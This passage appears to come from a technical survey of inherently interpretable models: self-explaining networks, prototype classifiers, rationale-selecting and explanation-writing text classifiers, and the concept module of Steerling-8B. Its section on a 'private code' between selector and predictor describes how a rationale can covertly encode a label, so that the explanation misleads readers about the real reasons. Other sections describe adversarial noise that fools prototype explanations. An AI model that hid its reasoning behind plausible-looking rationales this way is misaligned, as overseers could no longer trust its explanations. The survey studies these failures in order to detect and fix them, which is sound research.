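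| Total | | | 2.70 | | 0.35 |

The model answers "7", and the explanation is the list of contributions, with the diagonal stroke counting most.

But the network that computes the weights takes the whole image as input, so it could do the same calculation as any opaque network. Suppose an opaque network gives this image a score of 2.70 for "7". The weight network could calculate that score internally, set the diagonal stroke's weight to 2.70 / 0.9 = 3, and set the other two weights to zero. If it did this for every image, the model would copy the opaque network exactly, and every explanation would attribute the score to the diagonal stroke. It could also give the closed loop a weight of 27 and the others zero, which again makes 2.70 but attributes the score to a loop that is barely there. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that without further constraints their model is no more interpretable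 than any other deep network.

### The stability penalty

Their remedy is to make the weights behave almost like constants for similar inputs. If the weights were constant, a small change to the image could affect the score only by changing the concept values. Suppose someone brightens one pixel and the diagonal stroke's value rises from 0.90 to 0.91. With its weight fixed at 2.0, the score should rise by 0.02. If it rises by 0.05 instead, the other 0.03 came from changes in the weights. The penalty measures this discrepancy over all pixels at once:

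L_θ = ‖ ∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x) ‖

The first term is how the score changes with each pixel, and the second is how it would change if the weights stayed fixed (Jₕ records how each concept value changes with each pixel). Training adds λ × L_θ to the loss. The copying trick now increases the loss, because any pixel that affects the opaque network's score without affecting the diagonal-stroke concept adds to the penalty. But the penalty is only a proxy for stable weights. By the product rule, the difference inside it equals the sum of hᵢ∇θᵢ, so changes in several weights can cancel out and add nothing to the penalty.

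On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 99.11% with no penalty to 98.7% at λ = 1, the strongest setting, which means nearly 50% more errors. To measure stability, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched near each input for the largest change in the weights relative to the change in concept values. On tables of COMPAS scores and breast-cancer cases, stability and accuracy traded off as λ varied, though the penalty often improved accuracy, probably by discouraging overfitting. By this measure, their explanations were much more stable than those of LIME and the other post-hoc tools they tried.

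The measure treats only the weights as the explanation. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, attacked the concept values instead. They altered the pixels of a 9 so that its concept values came close to those of a 2, though people and the model still identified it as a 9. Across the test set, the distance in concept values from an altered image to the nearest image of a different digit was typically smaller than the distance from an unaltered image to the nearest other image of the same digit.

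They also attacked an older model that compares whole images with stored examples and uses constant weights. Those weights give the model a perfect stability score, yet an altered image of a 2 was closest to a stored 0, and the model still answered "2". The readable formula fixes how the parts are combined, but a neural network learns the parts, and neither the formula nor the penalty determines what those parts mean.

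### "This looks like that"

Instead of an abstract concept, a model can show the viewer a piece of a training photograph. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built such a classifier, called ProtoPNet, with Rudin on the team. It identifies a bird in four steps:

1. An ordinary image network turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid, in which each cell holds a list of numbers describing part of the picture.
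2. The model compares every cell with 2,000 stored prototypes, ten for each of 200 species. It converts the squared distance d² into a similarity score, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant, so close matches score high.
3. For each prototype, it keeps only the best match among the 49 cells.
4. It multiplies these scores by fixed weights and adds them up for each species.

In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head matched a prototype head with a similarity score of 6.499, and its wing matched a prototype wing with a score of 4.392. The viewer sees each matched region next to the training photograph the prototype came from. In the self-explaining network's notation, these scores are the concept values h, and the weights θ no longer depend on the image.

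Training has three stages. In the first, the algorithm trains the image network and the prototypes together, with the final weights fixed at 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all others. Besides the usual penalty for wrong answers, the loss pulls some part of each photograph towards a prototype of its own species and pushes all parts away from prototypes of other species. In the second stage, the algorithm replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a real training photograph of that species, so that the prototype can be displayed. The third stage adjusts only the final weights and drives the negative ones towards zero, so that the model relies less on reasons like "it is a sparrow because it doesn't look like a jay".

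Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with six ordinary networks trained on the same cropped bird photographs.

| Underlying network | Ordinary accuracy | With prototypes | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% | −0.3 |
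| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% | −2.1 |

The average loss in accuracy is under one point, but prototypes helped only the weakest networks. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%. This also tripled the number of prototypes to read, and combining three ordinary networks would probably have raised accuracy too.

### Does similar mean similar?

The explanation works only if what the model treats as similar also looks similar to the viewer. In one of two tests of this, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, added noise too faint for people to see, changing no pixel by more than 8 on a scale of 255, to make prototypes match the wrong part of a photograph. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the stomach. With ResNet-18 as the underlying network, they could move the match for at least one of the top five prototypes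 in 99.5% of the photographs tested.

Training the model on deliberately perturbed images cut that rate to 34%, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to 56.3%. That drop is far larger than the one from using prototypes. Someone has to craft this noise, and it fools ordinary networks too, so the failures it causes are weak evidence of how the explanations behave on normal photographs.

The second test used JPEG compression, which leaves faint artefacts in images. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species and left the other 100 alone, as might happen if the pictures came from two sources. The artefacts therefore revealed which half of the species a bird belonged to. The ResNet-18 model correctly identified 80.2% of test photographs compressed in the same pattern, but only 44.8% of the uncompressed originals. Its explanations still showed matching heads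 and wings, and had no way to indicate that compression had contributed to the match.

Compressing half the images at random during training made the similarity scores much less erratic but didn't remove the problem entirely. Accuracy on the original photographs was 76.3%, about the same as a normally trained model's, though with ResNet-34 the change lowered accuracy by about two points. Developers can use this method only against shortcuts they already know about.

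#### What a matching box leaves out

The box around a matched region can mislead. ProtoPNet enlarges its 7 × 7 map of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the top 5% of values, but each value in the map can depend on pixels well outside that box. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) found that the boxes are imprecise and often make a model look worse than it is, because it appears to rely on the background when it doesn't.

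Even an accurate box doesn't show whether two wings match in colour or in shape. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a description of the visual characteristics each prototype depends on. This doesn't change accuracy, but it is a post-hoc explanation of a model that was meant to explain itself. A later model, LucidPPN, builds the distinction in by processing colour separately from shape and texture. In a comparison by Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*, it scored 81.5% on birds, against 84.2% for an ordinary network.

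Researchers can also check whether a prototype matches the same part of the bird in different photographs. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) introduced two scores, using photographs in which people have marked the body parts. Consistency is the share of prototypes that match the same body part across different photographs, and stability is the share that still match the same part in a noisy copy of a photograph. Carretero and colleagues report that ProtoPNet scores 28.3% for consistency and 56.7% for stability. Most of its prototypes therefore do not represent a single part such as the head or the wing, even if the displayed example suggests that they do.

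Some of these faults are easy to fix. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) splits prototypes that mix up two parts, such as a head and a wing. Splitting ten of them raised their purity (how reliably a prototype matches one body part) from 0.84 to 0.90 without reducing accuracy.

Building prototypes in from the start may not be necessary. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) extracted prototypes from networks trained only for accuracy. On four underlying networks, these prototypes scored 4 to 9 points higher on consistency than earlier built-in ones, and the networks were also more accurate than nearly all the earlier designs. Chen and colleagues had objected that prototypes found afterward play no part in the model's calculation. That is a fair objection to a set of patches that merely look alike, but built-in prototypes have a similar problem when they match different body parts in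 different images, because viewers misread them even though the model uses them in its calculation.

### What people make of the explanations

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested ProtoPNet on 50 online participants per experiment, hiding the species names so that people had to rely on the explanations. Participants believed 73.2% of the correct predictions, but also 53.6% of the wrong ones. When asked to choose the right species from explanations for four candidates, they succeeded 54.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Their ratings of how similar the matched patches looked did not correlate significantly with the model's similarity scores.

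People shown a post-hoc heat map of an ordinary network did better on the four-way choice, at 71.2%, but believed even more of the wrong predictions, 67.2%. The comparison is rough because each method had its own interface. Although the explanations often failed to help them spot mistakes, participants across all the methods in the study said that a model without explanations would have to be 6.2 points more accurate before they would choose it for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points for high-risk ones such as driving.

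### The cost in 2026

Newer prototype models lose little accuracy, even on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs on which many earlier designs failed. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) keeps a trained image network frozen and matches its grid cells against a learned list of prototypes. On ImageNet, it lost 3.0 points of accuracy with ResNet-50, 1.3 with ConvNeXt-Large and 0.6 with a vision transformer. On birds, with the smaller ConvNeXt-Tiny, it scored 87.6%, compared with 88.4% for the ordinary network.

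Shorter explanations reduce accuracy more. When Janusz and colleagues kept only the ten most heavily weighted prototypes per species, accuracy on birds fell from 87.8% to 67.2%, and further training brought it back to 86.1%. Older models also use more prototypes than anyone would read. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) counted an average of 1,348 in ProtoPNet's full explanation of a single bird photograph. *Tell me why* (2025) proposes reporting the fraction of the prediction that the displayed prototypes account for, to show how much a shortened explanation leaves out.

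Carretero and colleagues' model, OPAL, matched or beat the ordinary network in 39 of 45 comparisons, with an average gain of 2.9 points. It gives each class five fixed prototype directions, which compete for each location in the image. On birds with ConvNeXt-Tiny, OPAL scored 85.6% and its baseline 84.2%. But Janusz and colleagues got 88.4% from an ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny on the same dataset, nearly three points more than OPAL. The gap between the two teams' ordinary networks is wider for ResNet-50, where they scored 72.6% and 84.5%. Differences in training probably explain much of OPAL's apparent advantage.

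*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) argues that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. It sets three conditions for a readable model: its concepts must mean what the user takes them to mean, its output must depend only on those concepts, and the user must be able to follow how it combines them. The self-explaining network fails the second condition because its weights depend on the whole image. ProtoPNet meets that condition, but its training does nothing to guarantee that its concepts mean what the user takes them to mean.

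A model's accuracy doesn't show whether it meets that first condition. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, 2026) gives the example of a model that may correctly label a cat while listing "vehicle" among its concepts. When Carretero and colleagues removed the two parts of OPAL that tie each prototype to a single place in the image, average accuracy over five datasets fell only from 90.3% to 90.1%, but consistency and stability dropped markedly.

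The missing tests matter most in medicine, where a viewer can't easily see that a match is absurd. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of prototype models for medical images, recommends checking whether removing the highlighted region lowers the prototype's similarity score, and whether removing the prototype changes the prediction. It found no study that had done both checks, and only one that had tested the explanations on clinicians, with a sample of ten.

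## Text classifiers trained to give a rationale

A text classifier can give a readable explanation without a list of concepts or a set of prototypes, because readers already understand the words of its input. Developers have trained classifiers to give rationales in three ways. A model can select a few words from the input and predict from those alone, which requires no human explanations. It can learn to rely on the words that people marked as the reason for the right answer. Or it can learn to write a reason by imitating explanations that people wrote.

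### Selecting words and predicting from them

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together. A selector reads the whole text and keeps or drops each word, and a predictor sees only the words that remain. Training minimises

cost = ‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁ Σₜ zₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

where x is the text, y is the right answer, and zₜ is 1 if the selector keeps word t and 0 if it drops it. The predictor's output is enc(z, x), so the first term is the prediction error. The second term charges λ₁ for every word kept. The third charges λ₂ each time the selection starts or stops, which favours whole phrases over scattered words.

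Lei and colleagues give the example of a beer review that awards five stars for appearance. A model that predicts this rating should select the six words "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" as its rationale. With λ₁ = 0.0003 and λ₂ = 0.0006, values in the range they used, the penalty for an unbroken six-word phrase is 6 × 0.0003 + 2 × 0.0006 = 0.003. The penalty for six isolated words would be 0.009, about as much as the average squared error of a network that reads whole reviews (0.0087, with ratings scaled from 0 to 1).

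The reviews came from a website where users rate a beer's appearance, smell, palate and taste separately. Lei and colleagues trained on the ratings and tested on 994 reviews in which people had labelled the topic of each sentence. For appearance, the selector kept 14% of the words, and 96.3% of those came from sentences about appearance. For smell and palate, it kept 7% of the words each time, and 95.1% and 80.2% of those came from sentences on the right topic. Choosing words by their attention weights instead gave 80.6% for appearance, 88.4% for smell and 65.3% for palate.

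The predictor saw only a small share of the text, but its error was only slightly higher than that of a network reading everything. Selecting text improved results in a second task, finding similar questions on a help forum for the Ubuntu operating system. The system's score for ranking matches rose from 53.0 with the full text of each question to 54.6 with about 12% of it, presumably because the questions contain a lot of irrelevant detail.

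These precision figures are weaker evidence of honesty than they look, because any word from the right sentence counts as correct, even a comma.

### A private code between selector and predictor

The rationale can be unfaithful even though the predictor receives only the words that the selector keeps. The selector processes the whole text, so it can compute the answer and encode it in its choice of words.

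Suppose there are 1,000 reviews, half of them positive, and each contains at least one full stop and one comma. The selector classifies 900 of them correctly from words like "delicious" and "watery". It then keeps only a full stop if it has classified the review as positive, and only a comma if negative. The predictor learns what each mark means and reaches 90% accuracy. The rationale is as short as possible, but it doesn't show a reader why the review was classified that way. The training loss doesn't penalize this. An honest one-word rationale would have the same loss, and one of several phrases would have a higher loss.

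Such a code can develop without anyone designing it. If the selector happens to keep full stops slightly more often in positive reviews, the predictor can reduce its error by treating them as weak evidence of a positive review. The selector can then reduce the error further by keeping them more consistently, which in turn leads the predictor to rely on them more.

This is leakage, like the "black wings" score that also carried the species of the bird. A simple test of faithfulness doesn't detect it. Replacing the full stop with a comma reverses the prediction, so the rationale correctly explains the predictor. But it doesn't explain the whole model, because it omits "delicious", which affected only the selector.

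Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) identified this failure in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* and illustrated it with punctuation, but the case they observed was less obvious. When they trained Lei and colleagues' model to classify descriptions of a beer's appearance, it tended to select colour words such as "dark-brown" and "yellow". Most of these descriptions begin with a colour, so the selector could use some colours as a code for "positive" and others for "negative". Accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a model that read the full text, which suggests that the code did not work well on new reviews. This evidence is not conclusive, because a colour can also be a real reason for liking a beer's appearance. A colour code would be more worrying than a punctuation code, though, because a reader could easily accept "yellow" as a reason.

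#### A third network that reads the leftovers

Yu and colleagues' remedy is to train a third network to predict the answer from the words the selector dropped. If L_p is the predictor's loss and L_c is the third network's loss, the selector has to pay an extra penalty of

max( L_p − L_c + h, 0 )

which disappears only when the leftover words are less informative than the rationale by a margin h. In the punctuation example, the leftovers still include "delicious", so the third network does about as well as the predictor and the selector pays roughly h. It can avoid the penalty by moving "delicious" into the rationale.

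They also tried a selector that first guesses the answer from the full text and then uses that guess when choosing words. This should improve accuracy, but it also makes a code easier to learn. The table gives results for beer descriptions, with rationales of about eight words, and for a 19-class task of naming the relation between two words in a sentence, such as cause and effect.

| Method | Beer, from rationale | Beer, from leftovers | Relations, from rationale | Relations, from leftovers |
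| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full text | 87.1% | | 77.8% | |
| Randomly chosen words | 74.3% | 83.1% | 51.8% | 64.9% |
| Lei and colleagues' method | 81.4% | 74.6% | 73.5% | 36.8% |
| The same with a third network | 82.9% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 30.9% |
| Selector that guesses first | 87.0% | 85.8% | 75.2% | 56.6% |
| The same with a third network | 85.3% | 73.6% | 76.2% | 29.1% |

On beer reviews, the selector that predicts the label before choosing its rationale was almost as accurate as a classifier that reads the full text, but its rationales contained almost no useful information. The words it left out predicted the label better than the words that remained after random deletion. Adding the third network lowered accuracy by 1.7 points but made the rationales much more informative. On relation classification, adding it improved both accuracy and the rationales.

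The remedy is incomplete. On the beer data, predictions made from the text outside the rationale were still 73.6% accurate, when guessing would give about 50%. Two people who read the descriptions with the rationale masked guessed the sentiment correctly 58.0% of the time, compared with 63.5% when Lei and colleagues' original method had chosen the rationale. Yu and colleagues proved that a selection with all the desired properties minimises their training objective, but the proof doesn't guarantee that training will find such a selection.

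Later researchers have proposed many other fixes, such as making the selector and predictor share one text-reading network. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) cites a 2022 argument that some of these fixes cannot rule out private codes, and traces the codes to spurious correlations that can appear even in a clean dataset. In the punctuation example, full stops have no relation to sentiment until the selector creates one. Stronger language models have not solved the problem either. According to *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025), recent experiments found that select-then-predict methods built on pretrained models produce poor rationales.

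### Training on the words that people marked

Another approach is to give the model the right reasons along with the right answers. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, let people mark the parts of an input that should not matter and then penalised the model for depending on them. They measured dependence by the input gradient, which is how much the output changes when one part of the input changes slightly. Their loss is

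error in the answers + λ₁ Σ ( A × gradient )² + λ₂ Σ θ²

where A is 1 for a part marked irrelevant and 0 otherwise, the middle sum runs over every part of every training example, and the last term is a common penalty on large weights θ. Gradients are cheap enough to recompute throughout training. For one newsgroup post, LIME needed about 2.6 seconds on a laptop, and the gradient took about half a millisecond.

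One experiment used handwritten digits with a small grey square in a corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in training but was random in testing. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy recovered to about 96%, the level for digits without squares. Another experiment added four flower measurements to breast-cancer records. Removing the measurements from the test data cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 92% to 81%. A network penalised for using them did almost equally well either way.

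Both results are good evidence of honesty because they do not depend on whether the gradient explains the network well. The network gave correct answers when the shortcut was useless, so it must have learned something else. But the researchers had planted the shortcuts, so they knew exactly where to mark them. They applied the method to images and tables, and their text experiments did not use human marks.

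#### Which marks help a text classifier

Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, tested human marks as supervision on three text datasets. The tasks were to judge whether an answer to a question about a passage is true (MultiRC), whether a Wikipedia extract supports a claim (FEVER), and whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI). Their models used BERT, a pretrained language model, as both selector and predictor. The simplest form of supervision replaces the length penalty with a penalty for each word on which the selector's choice differs from the human marks.

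| Accuracy | MultiRC | FEVER | e-SNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT reading the full text | 68.1% | 90.2% | 89.7% |
| Selection without human marks | 67.2% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| Selection trained on human marks | 67.0% | 90.7% | 87.8% |
| Best modified version | 71.2% | 91.5% | 90.1% |

Selecting words without human marks lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Adding the marks raised accuracy on FEVER and lowered it on the other two datasets. On MultiRC, accuracy hardly changed, but the rationales became more plausible. Their agreement with the human-marked words rose from 22.2 to 46.5 on the F1 score (which penalizes both missed words and wrongly selected ones).

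The marks do contain useful information. When Carton and colleagues took BERT trained on full MultiRC passages and showed it only the marked sentences, its accuracy rose from 68% to 74%. They then introduced errors into the marks. Adding irrelevant words did little harm, but dropping about 40% of the marked words erased the gain. On FEVER and e-SNLI, the model apparently needed more than 90% of the marked words.

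Some marks were harmful. BERT answered 26% of the MultiRC cases wrongly when given only the marked text, but would have answered 27% of those cases correctly from the full passage. Ignoring such marks during training made no difference or reduced accuracy, possibly because it left less training data.

Penalising the model more for missing important words than for selecting unimportant ones improved accuracy most reliably. Selecting whole sentences helped on MultiRC. A third change showed the predictor the entire text, with the selected words tagged as important, instead of hiding the rest. The gains were statistically significant on MultiRC and FEVER, but not on e-SNLI. They may be somewhat overstated, since each came from the best of 72 versions (36 on e-SNLI).

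All three winners used the tagging, which weakens the explanation because a predictor that can see the whole text can ignore the tags. Carton and colleagues acknowledge that such rationales give only a weak guarantee that the model used the important words. The most accurate models therefore lacked the main reason for trusting a selected rationale.

#### Marks and unfamiliar data

Human marks might help more on data that differ from the training set, as they did with the grey squares, but for text the evidence is mixed. Stacey and colleagues (2022) trained a model's attention to follow human marks on sentence pairs. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Ross, Peters and Marasović, 2022) reports that this improved accuracy on both familiar data and data from other sources. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) calls the results of such studies heterogeneous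 and cites a finding that guidance from rationales does not necessarily improve classification outside the training domain. The results probably differ from those for the digits because a person who marks the important words of a sentence is not marking a known shortcut, and the marked words may even include the shortcut.

### Writing a reason in words

Marked words don't show how they relate to each other. If a model highlights "woman" and "person", a reader can't tell whether it has learned that every woman is a person or that every person is a woman. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) therefore had workers write explanations for a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs. The second sentence of each pair follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). In one pair, the first sentence describes an adult holding a stick and the second an adult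 walking away empty-handed. The label is "contradiction", and the worker explained that holding a stick implies using one's hands.

The team added a network that generates explanations to an existing classifier and trained both on a weighted sum of the two losses. The classifier predicts a label, and the explanation network receives that label as its first word. They also built the reverse design, in which one network generates an explanation and another, trained separately, predicts the label from the explanation alone. They judged the explanations by hand on the first 100 test examples.

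| Design | Label accuracy | Correct explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No explanations | 84.01% | |
| Label first | 83.96% | 34.7% |
| Explanation first | 81.59% | 49.8% |
| Explanation first, with attention to single words | 81.71% | 64.3% |

Writing the explanation after the label did not lower label accuracy, but about two thirds of the explanations were wrong in the cases the team judged, all of which had a correct label. Writing the explanation first lowered accuracy by more than two points and gave better explanations. The team also tuned the label-first model for label accuracy and the others for explanation quality, so order was not the only difference between them.

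Correct explanations were much harder than correct labels to produce from only part of the input. The task requires both sentences of each pair, but a network that saw only the second still got 66 of the first 100 labels right. A similar network trained to write explanations got about 7 right. A correct explanation is therefore some evidence that a model has processed both sentences, though it doesn't show that the explanation led to the label.

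#### Does the order make the reason faithful?

If a model writes its label before its reason, the reason cannot have produced the label. At best, the same internal computation produced both. The reason is then close to a post-hoc explanation, even though the model learned to write it during training.

A network that writes its explanation before its label can still reveal the label through the explanation's wording. Camburu and colleagues found that a network could recover 96.83% of the labels from the human explanations alone, partly because the workers often used set phrases, such as "X implies Y" for entailment and "Just because X doesn't mean Y" for neutral pairs. A network that begins its explanation with "Just because" has in effect given its label, whatever words follow. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, make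 the general point that a network that explains first must implicitly infer a label to know what to explain.

A comparison of the two orders used T5, a newer pretrained model. The explanation-first design needed two copies of T5, with 440 million parameters instead of 220 million, and was still less accurate than a single model that learned labels and reasons together. On questions that require everyday knowledge, a separate network chose the right answer 62.0% of the time from the single model's reasons, 53.5% from the explanation-first design's reasons, and 84.8% from human reasons.

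Even reasons written by people were often insufficient without the question. For example, someone asked what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends might explain that it usually indicates a good time, which is hard to use without knowing the question. Letting the predictor also see the question raised accuracy by 5.6 points on one version of the dataset and 12.2 on another. Forcing every prediction to depend on the written reason alone therefore makes the predictor less accurate on tasks like these.

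Wiegreffe and colleagues then tested whether labels and reasons are connected inside the single model. They added increasing noise to the input and found that both outputs stayed stable up to about the same level and then failed together. When they masked the input words that most affected the reason and retrained the model, its labels got worse than when they masked random words. Masking the words that most affected the label likewise hurt the reasons more than masking random words. They describe these results as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. The noise test is weaker evidence than the masking test, since enough noise would ruin even two unrelated outputs, and here the model was producing gibberish by the time it failed.

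#### Reasons that contradict each other

In *Make Up Your Mind!*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) looked for contradictions in the explanation-first model with attention. They reversed one of the model's explanations by deleting "not" or changing the set phrase, and used another network to write a second sentence that might prompt the reversed explanation. Then they gave the new pair to the model.

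Given a sentence about a man snowboarding in midair, the model inferred that he was outside in the snow because "Snowboarding is done outside". But when the statement to judge was just that the man was outside, it answered "contradiction" because "Snowboarding is not done outside". The search started from 9,824 test pairs and found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations. A check of 100 suggested that about 443 of the 540 came from realistic sentences, a success rate of only 4.5%. The search probably missed others, because it counted a contradiction only if the model's words exactly matched the expected ones.

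The team points out that a contradiction does not prove that either explanation is unfaithful, because the model may really have used a bad rule in one of the cases. In this model the label depends only on the written explanation, so the text did determine the answer. But the text does not show why the network that wrote it produced opposite statements about snowboarding.

### Do written reasons make a model better?

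Ross, Peters and Marasović tested whether training models to write rationales makes them rely less on shortcuts. They trained more than 700 models, with 140 million to 774 million parameters, and tested them on cases where common shortcuts give wrong answers. Learning to write rationales often made models more robust on sentence-pair tasks when there were few training examples, but with many examples it tended to make them less robust than ordinary models. Larger models within a family usually benefited more.

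The effect on accuracy depended on the content of the reasons. With 1,000 training pairs, real reasons raised the accuracy of one model, BART-large, by 2.0 points on the hard cases, while reasons shuffled between examples lowered it by 2.5 (both differences are uncertain by a point or more). On everyday-knowledge questions, reasons for the right answer raised overall accuracy by 2.2 points, but reasons against the other answers lowered it by 4.1. Reasons against the other answers still lowered accuracy when they were cut to the same maximum length as reasons for the right one.

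All these models wrote the label before the rationale, because earlier work had found that this order gave better accuracy when models learn from written examples. This may not hold for much larger models that write long reasoning before answering, and reinforcement learning on such reasoning differs from training on written examples.

Newer work has also found mixed effects on performance. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that adding rationales to language models' training data sometimes made performance worse, and sometimes made the models more reliable, even compared with versions that had not had this training. Gains in performance and reliability rose together roughly linearly, and both depended on the difficulty of the task. A developer therefore can't assume that training on rationales will improve a model, and has to measure the effect on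 the task at hand.

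## Language models built to be interpretable: Steerling-8B and sparse transformers

Training a language model to mark words or write reasons leaves most of its computation as hard to follow as before. Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token as a list of several thousand numbers that dozens of layers update in turn. According to the announcement of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, people can't read such a network neuron by neuron because each neuron connects to thousands of others and most seem to perform many distinct functions. One neuron might respond to legal French, closing brackets in computer code and the names of rivers, so a reader can learn little from its activity about what the model is doing. A likely cause is superposition, in which a network has more features to represent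 than it has neurons, so it spreads each feature over many neurons.

Two recent projects changed how the model is built instead of interpreting a finished one. Guide Labs added a layer of concepts just before the output of its model Steerling-8B. OpenAI removed most of the connections throughout a much smaller model.

### The concept module in Steerling-8B

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights that adapts the concept bottleneck to writing text. The researchers work for Guide Labs, which ran the tests and has a commercial interest in the results because it sells this technology and serves the model through a product called Clarity.

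Most language models write one token at a time from left to right. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model. It starts with a block of 64 blanks, fills in the one it is most confident about, and repeats until the block is full. Because it sees so many blanks in training, it learns to treat a blank as missing information, so words in a prompt can later be replaced with blanks to test which ones mattered.

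The concept module sits between the last layer and the output. For each token, the layers produce a vector h of 4,096 numbers. Two small networks read h and give every concept a strength between 0 and 1. One covers 33,732 known concepts, which have names and training labels, and the other covers 101,196 discovered concepts, which the model develops without labels. Each concept also has its own vector of 4,096 numbers. Multiplying each vector by the concept's strength and adding up the results gives a known part k̂ and a discovered part û. Whatever remains is the residual, ε = h − k̂ − û. The output step receives the sum of all three, so the score of a candidate token y is

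score(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y is the list of output weights for that token. This split is exact. If the concept "association football" has a strength of 0.9 and its vector would add 2.0 to the score of "penalty" at full strength, it contributes 1.8.

But the three parts always add up to h, the vector an ordinary model would pass to its output, so the module, unlike the strict bottleneck in the bird classifiers, doesn't restrict what reaches the output. Only training discourages the model from relying on the residual ε, partly by deleting it at random, 10% of the time at first and 30% later.

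*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier, stricter module with no residual, so every prediction had to go through known or discovered concepts. Madsen and colleagues later compared the two designs in models with 1.5 billion weights and kept the residual. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four endings to a passage, accuracy levelled off at about 31% without the residual, compared with 36% with it. Guessing would give 25%, so the strict design lost almost half of the model's improvement over guessing.

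That result is hard to reconcile with the 2025 post, in which Ismail and colleagues reported that models with the strict module almost matched opaque ones on five benchmarks, including HellaSwag. The two sets of experiments may have differed in other ways, but the later comparison changed only the residual, so it shows more clearly how much a strict bottleneck reduces performance.

### Labels and training losses

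Guide Labs automated the labeling because a trillion tokens are too many to label by hand. A language model wrote short tags for 44 million passages, producing about 14 million different tags. Software grouped these into 80,000 clusters and discarded the incoherent ones. A language model then named the remaining clusters, and software merged near-duplicates. The company trained a smaller model to assign the resulting labels and used it to label about 11 billion passages.

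To check some of the names, nine annotators read lists of words typical of 100 concepts and tried to name what the words in each list had in common. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses and incoherent words in 17%. In a second round, on 34 concepts, annotators rated how well names fitted the words, without knowing where the names came from. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. This is decent evidence that the automatic names suit the labelled text, but it doesn't test whether a concept inside the trained model means what its name suggests.

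Steerling-8B learned from a sum of four losses with equal weights:

- The language loss penalises wrong guesses for the blanked-out tokens.
- The concept loss compares the known concepts with the labels. A label applies to a whole passage, so the model's probability that a concept occurs somewhere in it is 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…, where k₁, k₂ and so on are its strengths at the blanked-out tokens. Strengths of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give 0.75.
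- The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to supply whatever the correct known concepts leave out of h, which shrinks the residual.
- The independence loss penalises correlation between the known and discovered parts, so that they don't duplicate each other.

The language loss could still push extra information into the known concepts, which is the leakage found in image classifiers. To limit this, Guide Labs often replaced the model's predicted concepts with the correct labels during training. Madsen and colleagues tested phasing out these replacements completely instead of stopping at half the time. The capability measures didn't change. But when a language model rated from 1 to 5 how well the words each concept promotes fit its name, the rating stalled near 2.6 instead of reaching about 3.7. A concept's name can therefore become misleading without any change in benchmark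 scores. The final model had to work without labels, so Guide Labs phased them out in a later stage of training, and the rating held at 3.77.

### Tracing an output to concepts, words and training data

To explain a passage, Steerling-8B adds up each concept's contributions to the tokens in it and ranks the concepts by their totals. The later training stage limits the contributions to each token to those from the 32 strongest known concepts, the 128 strongest discovered concepts and the residual.

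A second explanation ranks the prompt's words by their effect on the output. For each word, the software moves in small steps from the learned blank to the actual word and adds up the effect of each step. Other methods of this kind start from an arbitrary value, such as all zeros, that the model never learned to treat as missing information. The learned blank is a better starting point, but the model still isn't trained on the points between a blank and a word.

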